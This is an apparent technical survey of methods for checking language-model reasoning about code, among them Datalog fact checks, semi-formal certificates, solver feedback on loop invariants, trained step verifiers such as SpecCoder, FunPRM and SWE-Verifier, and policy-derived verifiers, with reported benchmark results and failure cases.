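Suppose the agent misreads line 2 as `int d = 0;`, so the facts include `defZero("d", 2)` instead. No rule then produces `isUnsafe`, and the engine confirms the false claim that the program outputs only zeros. Omitting the fact for line 3 has the same effect. In both cases the engine applies the rules correctly, but to facts that are wrong or incomplete.

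For a program this simple, a compiler could supply the facts. In larger projects, some claims depend too much on interpretation for a compiler to settle, but program analysis can still check the facts they rest on. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for warnings from bug-finding tools, many of which are false alarms. In one case, a tool warned that a program might use part of a record before initialising it. The model judged that an earlier call to a helper function had initialised that part. This is only relevant if the helper received the same record, so the model has to cite that relation, and program analysis looks it up in a graph of the code. Judgements whose citations fail this check don't count toward the verdict.

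VulnSAGE rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. When Chen and colleagues switched off the citation check, VulnSAGE accepted 14 false alarms instead of 4 in one of their four collections. VulnSAGE still relies on the model's answer about whether the helper's initialisation was sufficient, so it checks only part of the implication that Sistla and colleagues left unchecked.

### What the Datalog check caught

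Sistla and colleagues first tried their method on 20 bugs in which a program had used an uninitialised value. A testing tool had already detected the bugs, so the agent only had to explain where the value came from. It explained each bug five times, and human judges considered 88 of the 100 explanations valid.

The Datalog check validated only 18 of the 88 explanations, mostly because the translating model left out facts they contained. Running the translation five times and pooling the facts raised the number to 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. The check validated none of the 12 invalid explanations.

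However, pooling might let one false fact complete a false proof. The property to be proved is that some value is uninitialised at one place, flows to another, and is used there, and extra facts can only make this easier to derive. Sistla and colleagues expect the formal checks to catch such inconsistencies, but none of those checks compares the facts with the code. Twelve invalid explanations are too few to show how often this would matter.

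In their other experiment, the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong about 8 of 20 pairs, and the check caught 6 of those 8 errors.

| Actual relation | Agent's answer | Pairs | Result of the Datalog check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Equivalent | 6 | Caught all 6 errors |
| Equivalent | Different | 2 | Missed both errors |
| Different | Different | 6 | Confirmed all 6 |
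| Equivalent | Equivalent | 6 | Confirmed 3, wrongly rejected 3 |

In one of the six errors the check caught, a change had replaced `session_input.has_value()` with a test that `IsEmpty(session_input)` is false. The agent treated the two tests as equivalent based on their names, even after seeing the definitions. But one function checks whether there is any data, and the other checks whether its size is zero. The Datalog rules treat functions with different names as different, so the check rejected the agent's claim.

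That caution accounts for most of the result. The check returned "different" for 17 of the 20 pairs. Always returning "different" would have caught the same six errors and confirmed the same six correct answers, so the Datalog analysis helped only on the three equivalent pairs it confirmed. The researchers also picked the pairs by hand, including 15 they chose because their analysis could handle them.

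### Certificates in ordinary language

Chandra, one of the researchers behind the Datalog work, later tried an approach without a logic language. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) argue that translating the semantics of whole repositories is impractical. They instead have the agent fill in a *semi-formal certificate*, a form in ordinary language where the agent must give evidence before stating a conclusion.

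Their main task is to decide whether two patches for the same bug would produce the same test results. The agent can search and read the project but can't run its code or tests. The certificate requires:

1. premises stating what each patch changes and what the tests check
2. a trace of how each test would run with each patch, ending in "pass" or "fail"
3. a test on which the patches differ, or a reason why there is none
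4. a conclusion based on the definition of equivalence.

An example from Django shows what the traces are for. Django had a bug in how it wrote years before 1000 with two digits, and two patches replaced the faulty line:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` gives `'0476'`, and patch 1 keeps the last two characters, `'76'`. Patch 2 also gives `'76'`. An agent without a certificate made this argument and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

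The agent with a certificate had to trace the call, so it looked up `format` and found that the file defines a function of that name. Python searches the file's own definitions before its built-in functions, so patch 1 calls the local `format`, which expects a date. Patch 1 passes it the number 476 instead, and Python raises an error when the function tries to read the day of the month from that number. The test for years before 1000 therefore fails with patch 1 and passes with patch 2.

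The unstructured argument had correct arithmetic but relied on a false, unstated premise. The certificate doesn't mention name lookup or `format`, but it helped because the agent had to open the file to complete the trace.

The Datalog method assumes that the model's claims about the code are true. The certificate addresses this assumption only by making the agent look at the code, since no program checks the finished traces. A person could check them, and would probably find that easier than reading a whole session. Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers, so their accuracy figures may include some correct answers with faulty arguments.

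### How much the certificate helped

For the first experiment, Ugare and Chandra collected 170 difficult pairs of patches. In some pairs, the patches looked alike but had different test results, and in others, both patches passed every test. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Without certificate | With certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy, equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
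| Accuracy, different pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10.08 | 28.17 |

The certificate nearly halved the errors but took 2.8 times as many steps. Judging from the percentages, there were 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. Errors fell from 22 to 7 on the equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on the non-equivalent pairs. This is less welcome than the overall figure suggests, because if one patch is known to be good, wrongly calling another equivalent to it lets a bad patch through.

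The second experiment used 200 patches written by a coding agent, half of them correct. Accuracy was 93.0% with the certificate and 87.0% without it. A single model call given only the problem statement and the patches reached 86.0%, so letting the agent explore the repository added almost nothing until it had the certificate to guide its search. The verifying agent compared each patch with the project's own fix and could read the tests that came with that fix. New code usually comes with neither, so the 93% doesn't carry over to it.

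On other tasks, the benefit depended on the model. With the certificate, Opus 4.5's score on 15 questions about code rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 84.2% to 84.8%. In locating bugs in Java projects, Opus 4.5 improved by about 5 percentage points and Sonnet 4.5 got slightly worse.

### Errors that survive the certificate

On the 170 pairs, the agent's most common remaining error was missing a difference, typically because it hadn't followed every relevant path or had overlooked a test assertion. On the 200 agent patches, the agent sometimes noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

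A careful certificate can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one example, the agent had to decide whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. It traced five functions, found a real case in which the directory could be missing, and concluded that the check was necessary. It had overlooked code further along that already handled this case. The answer would be wrong even if everything the agent traced was accurate, because the form doesn't show which function the agent has failed to open.

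The agent also guessed what library functions did when it couldn't read their source. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, argue that a claim about incomplete code is right or wrong only relative to assumptions about the missing part. In their example, a C function takes a record `s`, saves `s->a` as a pointer, overwrites the record with zeros, and returns the first element at that pointer. The function returns 0 if `a` is an array inside the record, but it may return anything if `a` points to memory elsewhere, because that memory isn't overwritten. Neither answer is justified without the record's definition. Liu and colleagues have a model write the missing code so that the claim can run as a complete program, which shows what someone would have to assume. A certificate could at least list such assumptions among its premises.

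### Agreement with tests is not agreement with intent

Ugare and Chandra define two patches as *equivalent modulo tests* if every test in the project's suite gives the same result for both. They can check this by running the tests, but it covers only the behavior the tests exercise. For example, programs for the two readings of the remove-duplicates request are equivalent modulo any suite whose lists contain no repeats. An agent could fill in a perfect certificate for that pair, and one of the programs would still not do what the user meant.

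Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, measured how often patches that pass the tests behave differently from the project's own fix. In their system, a model proposes inputs likely to make the two programs behave differently. Two other model sessions each predict the behaviour of one program without seeing the other, so neither can adjust its prediction to fit the other. Of 331 patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, the system flagged 109 as different. Running the code confirmed 94 of these, or 28.4% of all the patches.

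Some of these differences may not matter to any user, as with the audit in *SWE-Proof*. Kachroo and colleagues point out that deciding whether extra behaviour is an improvement takes knowledge of the task, which a comparison of two programs can't provide.

### Checking each step with a solver

A solver can check the individual steps of some arguments, and a program verifier can check the final result. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes LORIS, a system that does both for loop invariants, the facts about each pass through a loop that verifiers need for their proofs.

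In their example, `a` starts at 0 and `m` is positive:

```c
for (j = 1; j <= m; j++) {
  if (unknown()) a++; else a--;
}
```

The goal is to prove that $-m \le a \le m$ at the end. GPT-4o proposed the invariants $-(j-1) \le a \le j-1$ and $j \ge 1$. Both are true, but the verifier Frama-C couldn't prove the goal from them.

LORIS then asks the model to prove the failed condition in numbered steps. GPT-4o wrote that $j > m$ when the loop ends, and went on to substitute $j = m + 1$. A separate model session translates each step into an implication, in this case

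$$j > m \Rightarrow j = m + 1.$$

A solver rejects this, since $j$ could be 5 when $m$ is 3. LORIS reported the faulty step to the model, which added the missing invariant $j \le m + 1$. Together with $j > m$, this gives $j = m + 1$, and the proof succeeded.

Less specific feedback had made things worse. When the model was told only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the bound on `a` with the goal itself, $-m \le a \le m$. That isn't a usable invariant, because if $a = m$, another pass through the loop can raise `a` to $m + 1$.

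Li and colleagues tested LORIS on 460 C programs, each with a single loop. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 of them at least once in five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded, compared with about 85% for two earlier systems. Of its 2,141 successful runs, 882 succeeded only after feedback, though some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

In a sample of 108 steps, only 90 translations matched what the model had written. A bad translation can waste an attempt, but it can't get a false proof accepted, because Frama-C still has to prove the original program with the new invariants. This makes a bad translation much less dangerous than a false Datalog fact.

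Checking steps one at a time doesn't help when the whole plan is wrong. In one program LORIS failed to solve, the only line that could make `y` negative was unreachable. GPT-4.1 assumed `y` could be negative, and after feedback it tried to fix its reasoning about negative values instead of dropping the assumption.

### Letting fixed rules decide what counts as evidence

Most questions about a repository have no final proof of this kind. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, return to the certificate but move some decisions from the model to the *harness*, the ordinary program code that runs the agent's tools. The model proposes entries, and the harness decides whether to admit them, grades their evidence and allows or refuses a verdict. Mitchell and Wang (2026) use the same title for a separate proposal, which they haven't yet implemented.

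| Grade | What the harness has established |
|---|---|
| Open | Nothing yet |
| Filled | The model has written an entry |
| Cited | The entry refers to a file and line that exist |
| Witnessed | The harness ran a program and observed the event |

To judge a patch, the model must analyse a sample of the tests, cite code for each analysis, and predict whether each test passes. If it predicts that any test fails, the harness blocks it from accepting the patch. If it predicts that all of them pass, it must also re-examine its least certain prediction and account for the tests it didn't trace. Admitted entries remain visible to the model for the rest of the session, and anyone can check the finished certificate against the rules again without the model.

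These rules can block a verdict that contradicts the certificate, but they can't detect a false entry. In the Django example, an entry could cite the line containing `format(self.data.year, "04d")` for the false claim that it calls Python's built-in function. The entry would still get the grade "cited", because the line exists. He and colleagues acknowledge that this grade doesn't show that a claim follows from the cited code.

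They compared the system, AgInt, with a plain agent and with Ugare and Chandra's certificate. The agents had to predict whether a patch would pass tests they could read but not run. Half the patches in each collection were good, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and collection | Plain agent | Certificate | AgInt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench-Live | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
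| Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSWE | 65.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5, SWE-bench-Live | 54.7% | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5, DeepSWE | 48.5% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

The original certificate helped little or not at all here, except with Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE. The figures for the plain agent and the certificate come from single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. All the results are far below the 93% from Ugare and Chandra's experiment, probably in part because these agents never saw the correct fix and the patches came from newer benchmarks, which He and colleagues chose so that the models wouldn't remember the answers.

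AgInt helped the weaker model, GLM-5, most on SWE-bench-Live. GLM-5 had been accepting nearly every patch, and under the new rules it rejected almost three times as many of the bad ones. In a separate test, He and colleagues gave GLM-5 the old certificate but kept the certificate's entries in view, as AgInt does. This barely improved the model's judgement of patches. The redesigned form and the rules for allowing a verdict mattered more. For locating bugs, however, keeping the entries in view brought most of the gain.

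The grade "witnessed" provides much stronger evidence. He and colleagues used it to check warnings from bug-finding tools. The model had to write a program that triggers the suspected fault, and the harness ran the program and gave the grade only if the fault occurred at the flagged line. AgInt confirmed 293 of 475 warnings about null references this way, compared with 253 for an agent with ordinary command-line access. On 142 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, AgInt confirmed the fault in every faulty program and in none of the repaired ones, although the model tried to trigger a fault in 138 of the repaired programs.

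A failed attempt to trigger a fault doesn't show that the code is free of it, because another input might still trigger it. The method also depends on faults that the harness can detect without information about the request, such as a crash. A function that removes the wrong duplicates runs normally, so the harness would need a test or a specification that rejects its output.

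## Training models to check single steps (SpecCoder, FunPRM and SWE-Verifier)

Certificates make a model write out its steps, but they rely on prompting alone. Researchers have also trained models to judge individual steps, which requires thousands of steps labelled as right or wrong. This works well in mathematics, where a written solution divides into lines, and each line either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. Code doesn't divide naturally into steps that can be judged this way, because a line like `i = 0` is neither right nor wrong until another line uses `i`.

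Some early systems treated every line of code as a step. *RM -RF* (2026) describes one that labelled each line by compiling altered versions of the program. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) object in *FunPRM* that this divides some programs into hundreds of steps, which take a lot of computation to check.

More recent systems use larger steps. SpecCoder writes assertions about the program's state at chosen points, FunPRM scores functions, and SWE-Verifier scores a coding agent's next action. A computer can test SpecCoder's assertions by running them, but the scores from FunPRM and SWE-Verifier are only a trained model's estimates.

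### Assertions inside the program (SpecCoder)

Suppose a program has to merge overlapping intervals. The usual method sorts the intervals by start point, then goes through the list and joins each interval to the previous one if they overlap. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, give an example that sorts by end point instead:

```python
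def merge_intervals(intervals):
    intervals.sort(key=lambda p: p[1])
    merged = []
    for start, end in intervals:
        if not merged or merged[-1][1] < start:
            merged.append([start, end])
        else:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
    return merged
```

For the input `[[10, 20], [1, 100]]`, the program keeps `[10, 20]` first because 20 is less than 100. It then extends this interval to 100 and returns `[[10, 100]]`, but the right answer is `[[1, 100]]`. A test of the output would show that something is wrong, but not where. An assertion placed right after the sort locates the fault:

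`assert all(intervals[i][0] <= intervals[i+1][0] for i in range(len(intervals) - 1))`

It compares the start points 10 and 1 and fails before the merging begins.

This assertion depends on the method as well as on what the user wants. A program that sorts by end point and merges backwards from the last interval can be correct, but the assertion would reject it. Conditions on intermediate steps make it easier to locate where a program fails, but they only suit programs that work in the expected way.

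### The same idea in ordinary language (HoarePrompt)

The sentence "the intervals should be sorted by start point before merging" expresses the same condition, but a computer can't run it. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, uses notes like this. A language model first describes the valid inputs, then goes through the program and writes down what must be true of the variables after each block. For the line `x = x.split()[0]`, the note before it might be "x is a full name" and the note after it "x is a first name". Finally, the model reads the request and the annotated program and judges whether the program meets the request.

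Loops are the hardest part to describe, so HoarePrompt has the model describe the first three passes one at a time, then generalise. In one example, a model that tried to describe a whole loop at once wrongly described a variable as the smallest difference between neighbouring elements of a list. After working through three passes, it correctly described the variable as the smallest difference between the first element and any other element.

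The notes helped a lot with one simple bug. A program was supposed to find the largest product of any sublist, but an indentation error made it update its best result only once, after the loop ended. Qwen2.5-72B identified the bug in 35% of its responses without the notes and 85% with them.

The gain was much smaller on 645 solutions to contest problems, half of them wrong. With HoarePrompt, four models reached a balanced accuracy of 58% to 63%, which was 3 to 6 percentage points better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on correct programs and on wrong ones, so guessing gives 50%.) HoarePrompt used about 64 times as many tokens.

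No program checks the notes, so an incorrect description of a loop can lead to a wrong final verdict. Bouras and colleagues also found that when code resembled the request, the model sometimes accepted the code despite notes that contradicted it.

### How SpecCoder selects useful assertions

Code models often can't write runnable assertions without extra training. For example, one such model wrote "assert" followed by an English sentence about a divisor. Even assertions that run are often too weak or too strict.

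Le-Anh and colleagues therefore built training examples by running candidate assertions:

1. They collected programs written by people, each of which passed all of its tests. Every problem had more than 30 tests.
2. A model wrote mutants of each program by changing one line. The researchers kept mutants that passed at least one test and failed at least one.
3. A teacher model inserted assertions into the correct program without changing its code.
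4. The system ran the assertions in the correct program and in the mutants, and returned the results to the teacher for revision.

Each assertion gets two scores:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{tests where the assertion always holds}}{\text{tests where the correct program reaches it}}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{eligible mutants that violate the assertion}}{\text{eligible mutants}}$$

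A mutant is eligible only if it reaches the assertion and its changed line comes earlier in the program. An assertion just after the sort can't be expected to catch a mistake in the merging loop below it. The system accepts an annotated program only if every assertion has a correctness of 1 and, where there are eligible mutants, a completeness of at least 0.9.

For the merging program, one mutant is the version that sorts by end point. Three possible assertions after the sort would fare as follows:

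| Assertion | Correct program | Mutant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list has a length of at least 0 | Holds | Holds | Too weak |
| No two intervals overlap | Fails on `[[10, 20], [1, 100]]` | Fails | Too strict |
| Start points are in order | Holds | Fails on `[[10, 20], [1, 100]]` | Useful |

Rewarding a model only for passing a verifier encourages it to write empty specifications. This selection avoids that problem because an assertion that is always true is never violated, so it scores 0 for completeness.

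SpecCoder, the resulting model, learned to add the accepted assertions to both correct programs and mutants. Its training target for a mutant was the correct program's assertions, which discouraged it from writing assertions that matched the faulty behaviour.

### Results on HumanExec

Le-Anh and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and tested them on HumanExec, their collection of 150 contest problems with correct and faulty human-written solutions. The table shows the average scores of assertions the models inserted into correct solutions.

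| Model size (parameters) | Correctness, before → after training | Completeness, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.78 |
| 14 billion | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.77 |
| 32 billion | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.68 |

The gain in completeness is large. The paper's headline figure of 358% is for the smallest model, which rose from 0.17 to 0.78. Correctness is still a problem, because SpecCoder's assertions often fail in tests of correct programs, and each such failure is a false alarm. The teacher's assertions had to hold in every such test.

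The completeness scores also come from mutants, and faults made by people tend to be harder to catch. Le-Anh and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which models judged whether solutions were correct, including faulty ones that contestants had submitted. The 32-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy was 69.3% when it was simply asked, 72.7% with HoarePrompt and 73.3% with SpecCoder's assertions. SpecCoder's advantage over HoarePrompt is negligible, but HoarePrompt used about 45 times as many tokens.

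The assertions helped less with repair. The same model fixed 28.3% of faulty programs on its first attempt with the assertions, 26.1% without them, and 27.9% with another method that describes the code's purpose in ordinary language.

SpecCoder's training labels come from tests. An assertion entered the training data because it held in a program that passed its tests and failed in mutants of that program that failed the tests. When SpecCoder later annotates code for a new request, the assertions depend on its interpretation of that request, so they may reflect the same misreading as the code.

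### Functions as steps (FunPRM)

FunPRM is a *process reward model*, a model trained to score partial solutions step by step. Its prompt tells the generating model to divide a program into functions, put the main function first and begin each function with a docstring. Each function then counts as a step.

In one example, the task is to find the median of two sorted arrays. The first step is a main function that outlines a binary search. The second is a helper function that finds the values on either side of a possible dividing point, and the third is another that checks whether that point is the right one.

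After each function, FunPRM reads the problem and the code so far, then predicts either a plus sign (correct so far) or a minus sign. If it gives these signs the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the score is

$$r = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}.$$

A program's score is the average of its functions' scores. The generating model writes eight programs for each problem, and FunPRM picks the one with the highest score.

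### Estimating whether an unfinished program is right

A main function can't run properly until the helpers it calls are written, so FunPRM gets its training labels from *sampled completions*. A model finishes the partial program several times, and the label is the share of finished programs that are correct. If six of eight completions pass the tests, the main function gets a label of 0.75.

Such labels are noisy partly because of chance. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. More samples would reduce this error, but other errors would remain.

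One problem is that the label depends on the completing model. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the label measures whether that model can still reach a correct answer, so a good first function gets a low label if the model is too weak to write the rest. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes the opposite error in mathematics, where a wrong step gets a good label because the model corrects it later. The same could easily happen with functions. If the main function passes a position that is one too high, the completing model can write a helper that subtracts one, and the program will pass its tests.

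*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that the correctness of a step is a property of the step itself. By that standard, sampled completions show whether a particular model can still finish the program correctly, not whether the step is correct.

### Correcting the labels with finished programs

Finished programs have much better labels, because tests can show whether they work. Zhang and colleagues use these to adjust the labels of unfinished ones. Each noisy label gets a correction that starts out adjustable, and training repeats three operations:

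1. Update the process reward model slightly, using the corrected labels for partial programs.
2. Measure how well the updated model scores finished programs, whose test results are known.
3. Change the corrections in the direction that would have reduced the error on the finished programs.

Let $f_\phi$ be the process reward model with parameters $\phi$, $S_n$ the partial programs and $\hat R$ their noisy labels. The function $g_\theta$ adds the corrections $\theta$ and keeps each result between 0 and 1. With learning rate $\eta$ and prediction error $L$, the first operation is

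$$\hat\phi = \phi - \eta \nabla_\phi L\big(f_\phi(S_n), g_\theta(\hat R)\big).$$

The other two look for corrections that minimise $L(f_{\hat\phi}(S_m), R)$, where $S_m$ are the finished programs and $R$ their test results.

Suppose a correct main function has a label of 0.2 because the completing model kept failing. Training on that label may lower the trained model's scores for similar finished programs that pass their tests. If it does, the correction raises the label. This evidence is indirect, since nothing tests the main function alone. The correction doesn't fix a wrong label that has no effect on the scores of finished programs.

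### What FunPRM gained

Zhang and colleagues' best-known result uses OpenAI's o4-mini on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest tasks.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 77.1% |
| Selection by a model that scores only whole programs | 79.4% |
| FunPRM without label correction | 80.2% |
| FunPRM | 80.9% |

There are so few problems that label correction accounts for just one additional solution. Removing the division into functions also reduced the number of problems solved by one. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version by the same team, reached the same 80.9% with a smaller scoring model and four candidate programs instead of eight.

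A larger test, on 454 problems with four weaker generating models, is more informative. FunPRM solved 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the problems than the generating models alone, 0.9 to 2.7 points more than selection by whole-program scores, and 0.4 to 2.4 points more than a process reward model that treats each line as a step. The benefit looks real but modest, and some of it may come from the prompt, which changes how the generating model writes its programs.

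Functions aren't always useful steps either. Some of the hard problems had solutions with only one function, and for those FunPRM gives a single score to the whole program.

These experiments measure which program FunPRM picks, so they give little evidence about whether its scores for individual functions are right. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a direct check on a related task, writing tests that expose bugs. A process reward model trained for that task agreed with human-verified labels on 77% of the steps.

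FunPRM's labels also come from tests, both for the finished programs and for the completions. A high score means the code looks like the beginning of a program that would pass them. Passing the tests is a fair substitute for matching the user's intent on contest problems, but not when a request is vague.

### Testing each function separately

Someone who already has a correct program can test a function without having a model finish the rest. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, rewrote correct solutions as several functions and had a model write unit tests for each. The generating model then wrote its own versions of the functions. The researchers labelled each version by putting it into the correct program in place of the original and running its unit tests. The label therefore doesn't depend on mistakes in the other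 functions or on how well another model finishes the program.

The labels were good at locating faults. In programs with both passing and failing functions, replacing the failing ones with the originals repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of passing functions repaired only 1.2%.

In each of three training sets, more than 1,000 programs passed their overall tests even though at least one function failed its own tests. The overall tests had presumably missed an edge case. Some of these faults may be harmless, because the rest of the program may never call the function with the input that breaks it, but they were still useful for training. When Nechnech and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to prefer correct functions, it solved 12.8% of a set of hard tasks, compared with 11.5% when they trained it on whole-program results alone. The gain disappeared when they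 left out the function labels that conflicted with the whole-program results.

They also tried replacing the unit tests with GPT-5.4 mini's judgement. Its labels matched the test results for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, much like the overcorrection that Jin and Chen found in reviews of whole programs. Training on these labels made the generating model worse.

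### Scoring an agent's next action (SWE-Verifier)

A coding agent alternates between taking actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running tests, and reading their outputs. A bad action can send it down a wrong path that takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to process a longer history for every later action. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of the same name to score each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

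Let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's proposed action and $v(h_t, a_t)$ its score from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it samples more actions and carries out the one with the highest score:

$$a_t^* = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } v(h_t, a_t) \ge \tau \\ \arg\max_{a \in A_t} v(h_t, a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, the set $A_t$ contains three actions, including the original one. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the agent is about to submit a patch it hasn't tested. SWE-Verifier scores this action 0.1, so the agent samples two alternatives. Running the tests scores 0.8 and rereading the patch scores 0.6, so the agent runs the tests.

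Zou and colleagues call this *selective verification*. A "verified" step here is one where the agent compared alternatives, and no proof is involved.

The training data came from 500 successful sessions by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, the researchers sampled five actions from weaker and stronger models, removed near-duplicates and ran the rest. GPT-5.6 then read the history, the actions and their immediate outputs, and scored each action against a checklist. SWE-Verifier, which has 4 billion parameters, learned to predict these scores without seeing the outputs. The best version writes a checklist first, then scores the action in a separate call.

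### What selective verification costs

Zou and colleagues compare costs with an ordinary session, which costs $x$ for the text the generating model reads and $y$ for the text it writes. Running $n$ complete sessions and choosing the best costs at least $n(x+y)$. If the agent instead samples $n$ actions at a share $c$ of its steps, the cost of the generating model is roughly

$$(1-z)\big\{x[1+\alpha c(n-1)] + y[1+c(n-1)]\big\}.$$

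Here $z$ is the fraction by which better actions shorten the session, and $\alpha$ is the price of rereading a history the provider has stored, as a fraction of the normal price.

For example, if $x$ is four times $y$, $\alpha = 0.2$, and there are three candidates and no shortening, comparing actions at every step costs 1.72 times as much as an ordinary session. Comparing them at only 3.43% of steps costs 1.02 times as much. In the experiments, these ratios were higher, at 2.26 and 1.09.

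These figures leave out the cost of SWE-Verifier, which the researchers count as zero because the model is small and runs locally. But it has to score every proposed action, including the large majority that the agent carries out unchanged.

### A small gain, and the spread between runs

The main experiment used two models to generate code for all 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average share of issues resolved, with the reported spread, and the cost relative to an ordinary session.

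| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: resolved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Best of three complete sessions, chosen by the generating model | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Every step, chosen by the generating model | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Selected steps, untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
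| Selected steps, SWE-Verifier | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

With MiniMax-M2.7, SWE-Verifier resolved about nine more issues out of 500 while comparing actions at 3.43% of steps, or between one and two steps per session. The spreads of the two results overlap, so the gain could be partly luck. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for this model using 202 issues from the same benchmark.

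The result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing because the spreads don't quite overlap, the researchers didn't tune the threshold for this model, and SWE-Verifier hadn't trained on the model's actions.

Most of the improvement didn't require training. Without training, the same small model still raised MiniMax-M2.7 to 76.93%, though it compared actions at 12.61% of steps. Training mainly made comparisons less frequent and sessions cheaper.

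Checking more steps could make results worse. With a simpler trained version of the verifier, the agent resolved 72.28% of the 202 issues when actions were compared at 0.47% of steps, but only 67.16% when they were compared at every step. That is slightly less than the 68.48% it resolved without a verifier. The researchers suggest this happened because the verifier was trained on very different actions from several models, whereas one agent's alternatives often differ only slightly. If so, SWE-Verifier is better at noticing a bad action than at choosing between two similar ones.

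It also matters when the agent compares actions. In a preliminary experiment with MiniMax-M2.7, the agent resolved 75.0% of issues when it compared actions at every fifth step and 76.6% when it did so only near the end of a session. Each result comes from a single run, but one case shows why the end may matter. In four sessions on the same issue in the astronomy library astropy, the agent found a working repair and confirmed it with tests. In two of them, it then left a necessary generated file out of the final patch, so the submitted patch differed from the code it had tested.

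### When the teacher is wrong

SWE-Verifier's labels come from a teacher model, GPT-5.6. The teacher reads the issue, so its scores can reflect requirements that no test covers, but they are still a model's judgments. A high score from SWE-Verifier means that GPT-5.6 would probably score the action highly too.

Zou and colleagues examined one decision closely. A function in the tool cookiecutter was supposed to recognise whether a web address led to a Git or a Mercurial repository, but it classified two Mercurial addresses as Git. The existing tests also required it to accept GitHub addresses without the ending `.git` and to reject unknown addresses. The researchers gave five possible actions to a teacher under three conditions:

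| What the teacher had | Its choice | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The actions only | An edit that fixes the two addresses | Still treats unknown addresses as Git |
| The actions and their outputs | An edit that also rejects unknown addresses | Rejects valid GitHub addresses without `.git` |
| The actions, their outputs and a checklist | Testing the two addresses again | Makes no progress on the repair |

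The researchers consider the last choice correct because both edits would have broken something and another test is harmless. But the agent had already run this test and confirmed the bug. The teacher with the checklist still wrote that the two addresses might already be classified correctly, and used this to justify testing them again. Avoiding the two faulty edits was sensible, but a model trained on this label would also learn to favor repeating a test whose result the agent already had.

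## Turning a written policy into verifiers that give feedback (interwhen)

Few tasks come with the labelled steps needed to train a step-wise verifier, but many have a written policy, such as a phone company's handbook for its customer service staff. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) turns such policies into small programs that check a model's work as it proceeds. The system, from Microsoft Research and three universities, needs no training. When a check fails, the model gets a message about the violation and continues from the point where the check started.

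### From a rule to a verifier

The first phase runs once, before any task begins. A strong model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiments) receives the policy, a description of the task and a list of the tools the agent can call. It writes a verifier for each rule and a map of which verifiers apply to which actions. For a telecom policy with 20 rules, this phase cost about $2.

One rule for an online shop requires refunds for cancelled orders to go back to the payment source. The model turns this into a function called `check_refund_mode` and links it to the tool call `cancel_order`. In outline, the function might look like this:

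```python
def check_refund_mode(order_id, payment_source, refund_target):
    if payment_source is None or refund_target is None:
        return "unknown", ""
    if refund_target == payment_source:
        return "true", ""
    return "false", f"Refund order {order_id} to the {payment_source}."
```

Suppose a customer paid for order 1042 by credit card, and the agent proposes `cancel_order(1042, "bank account")`. The order number and refund target come from the tool call, and the payment source comes from earlier in the session. The verifier returns "false", so the order stays open and the agent receives the message "Refund order 1042 to the credit card". The agent can then propose the same call with the credit card, which passes.

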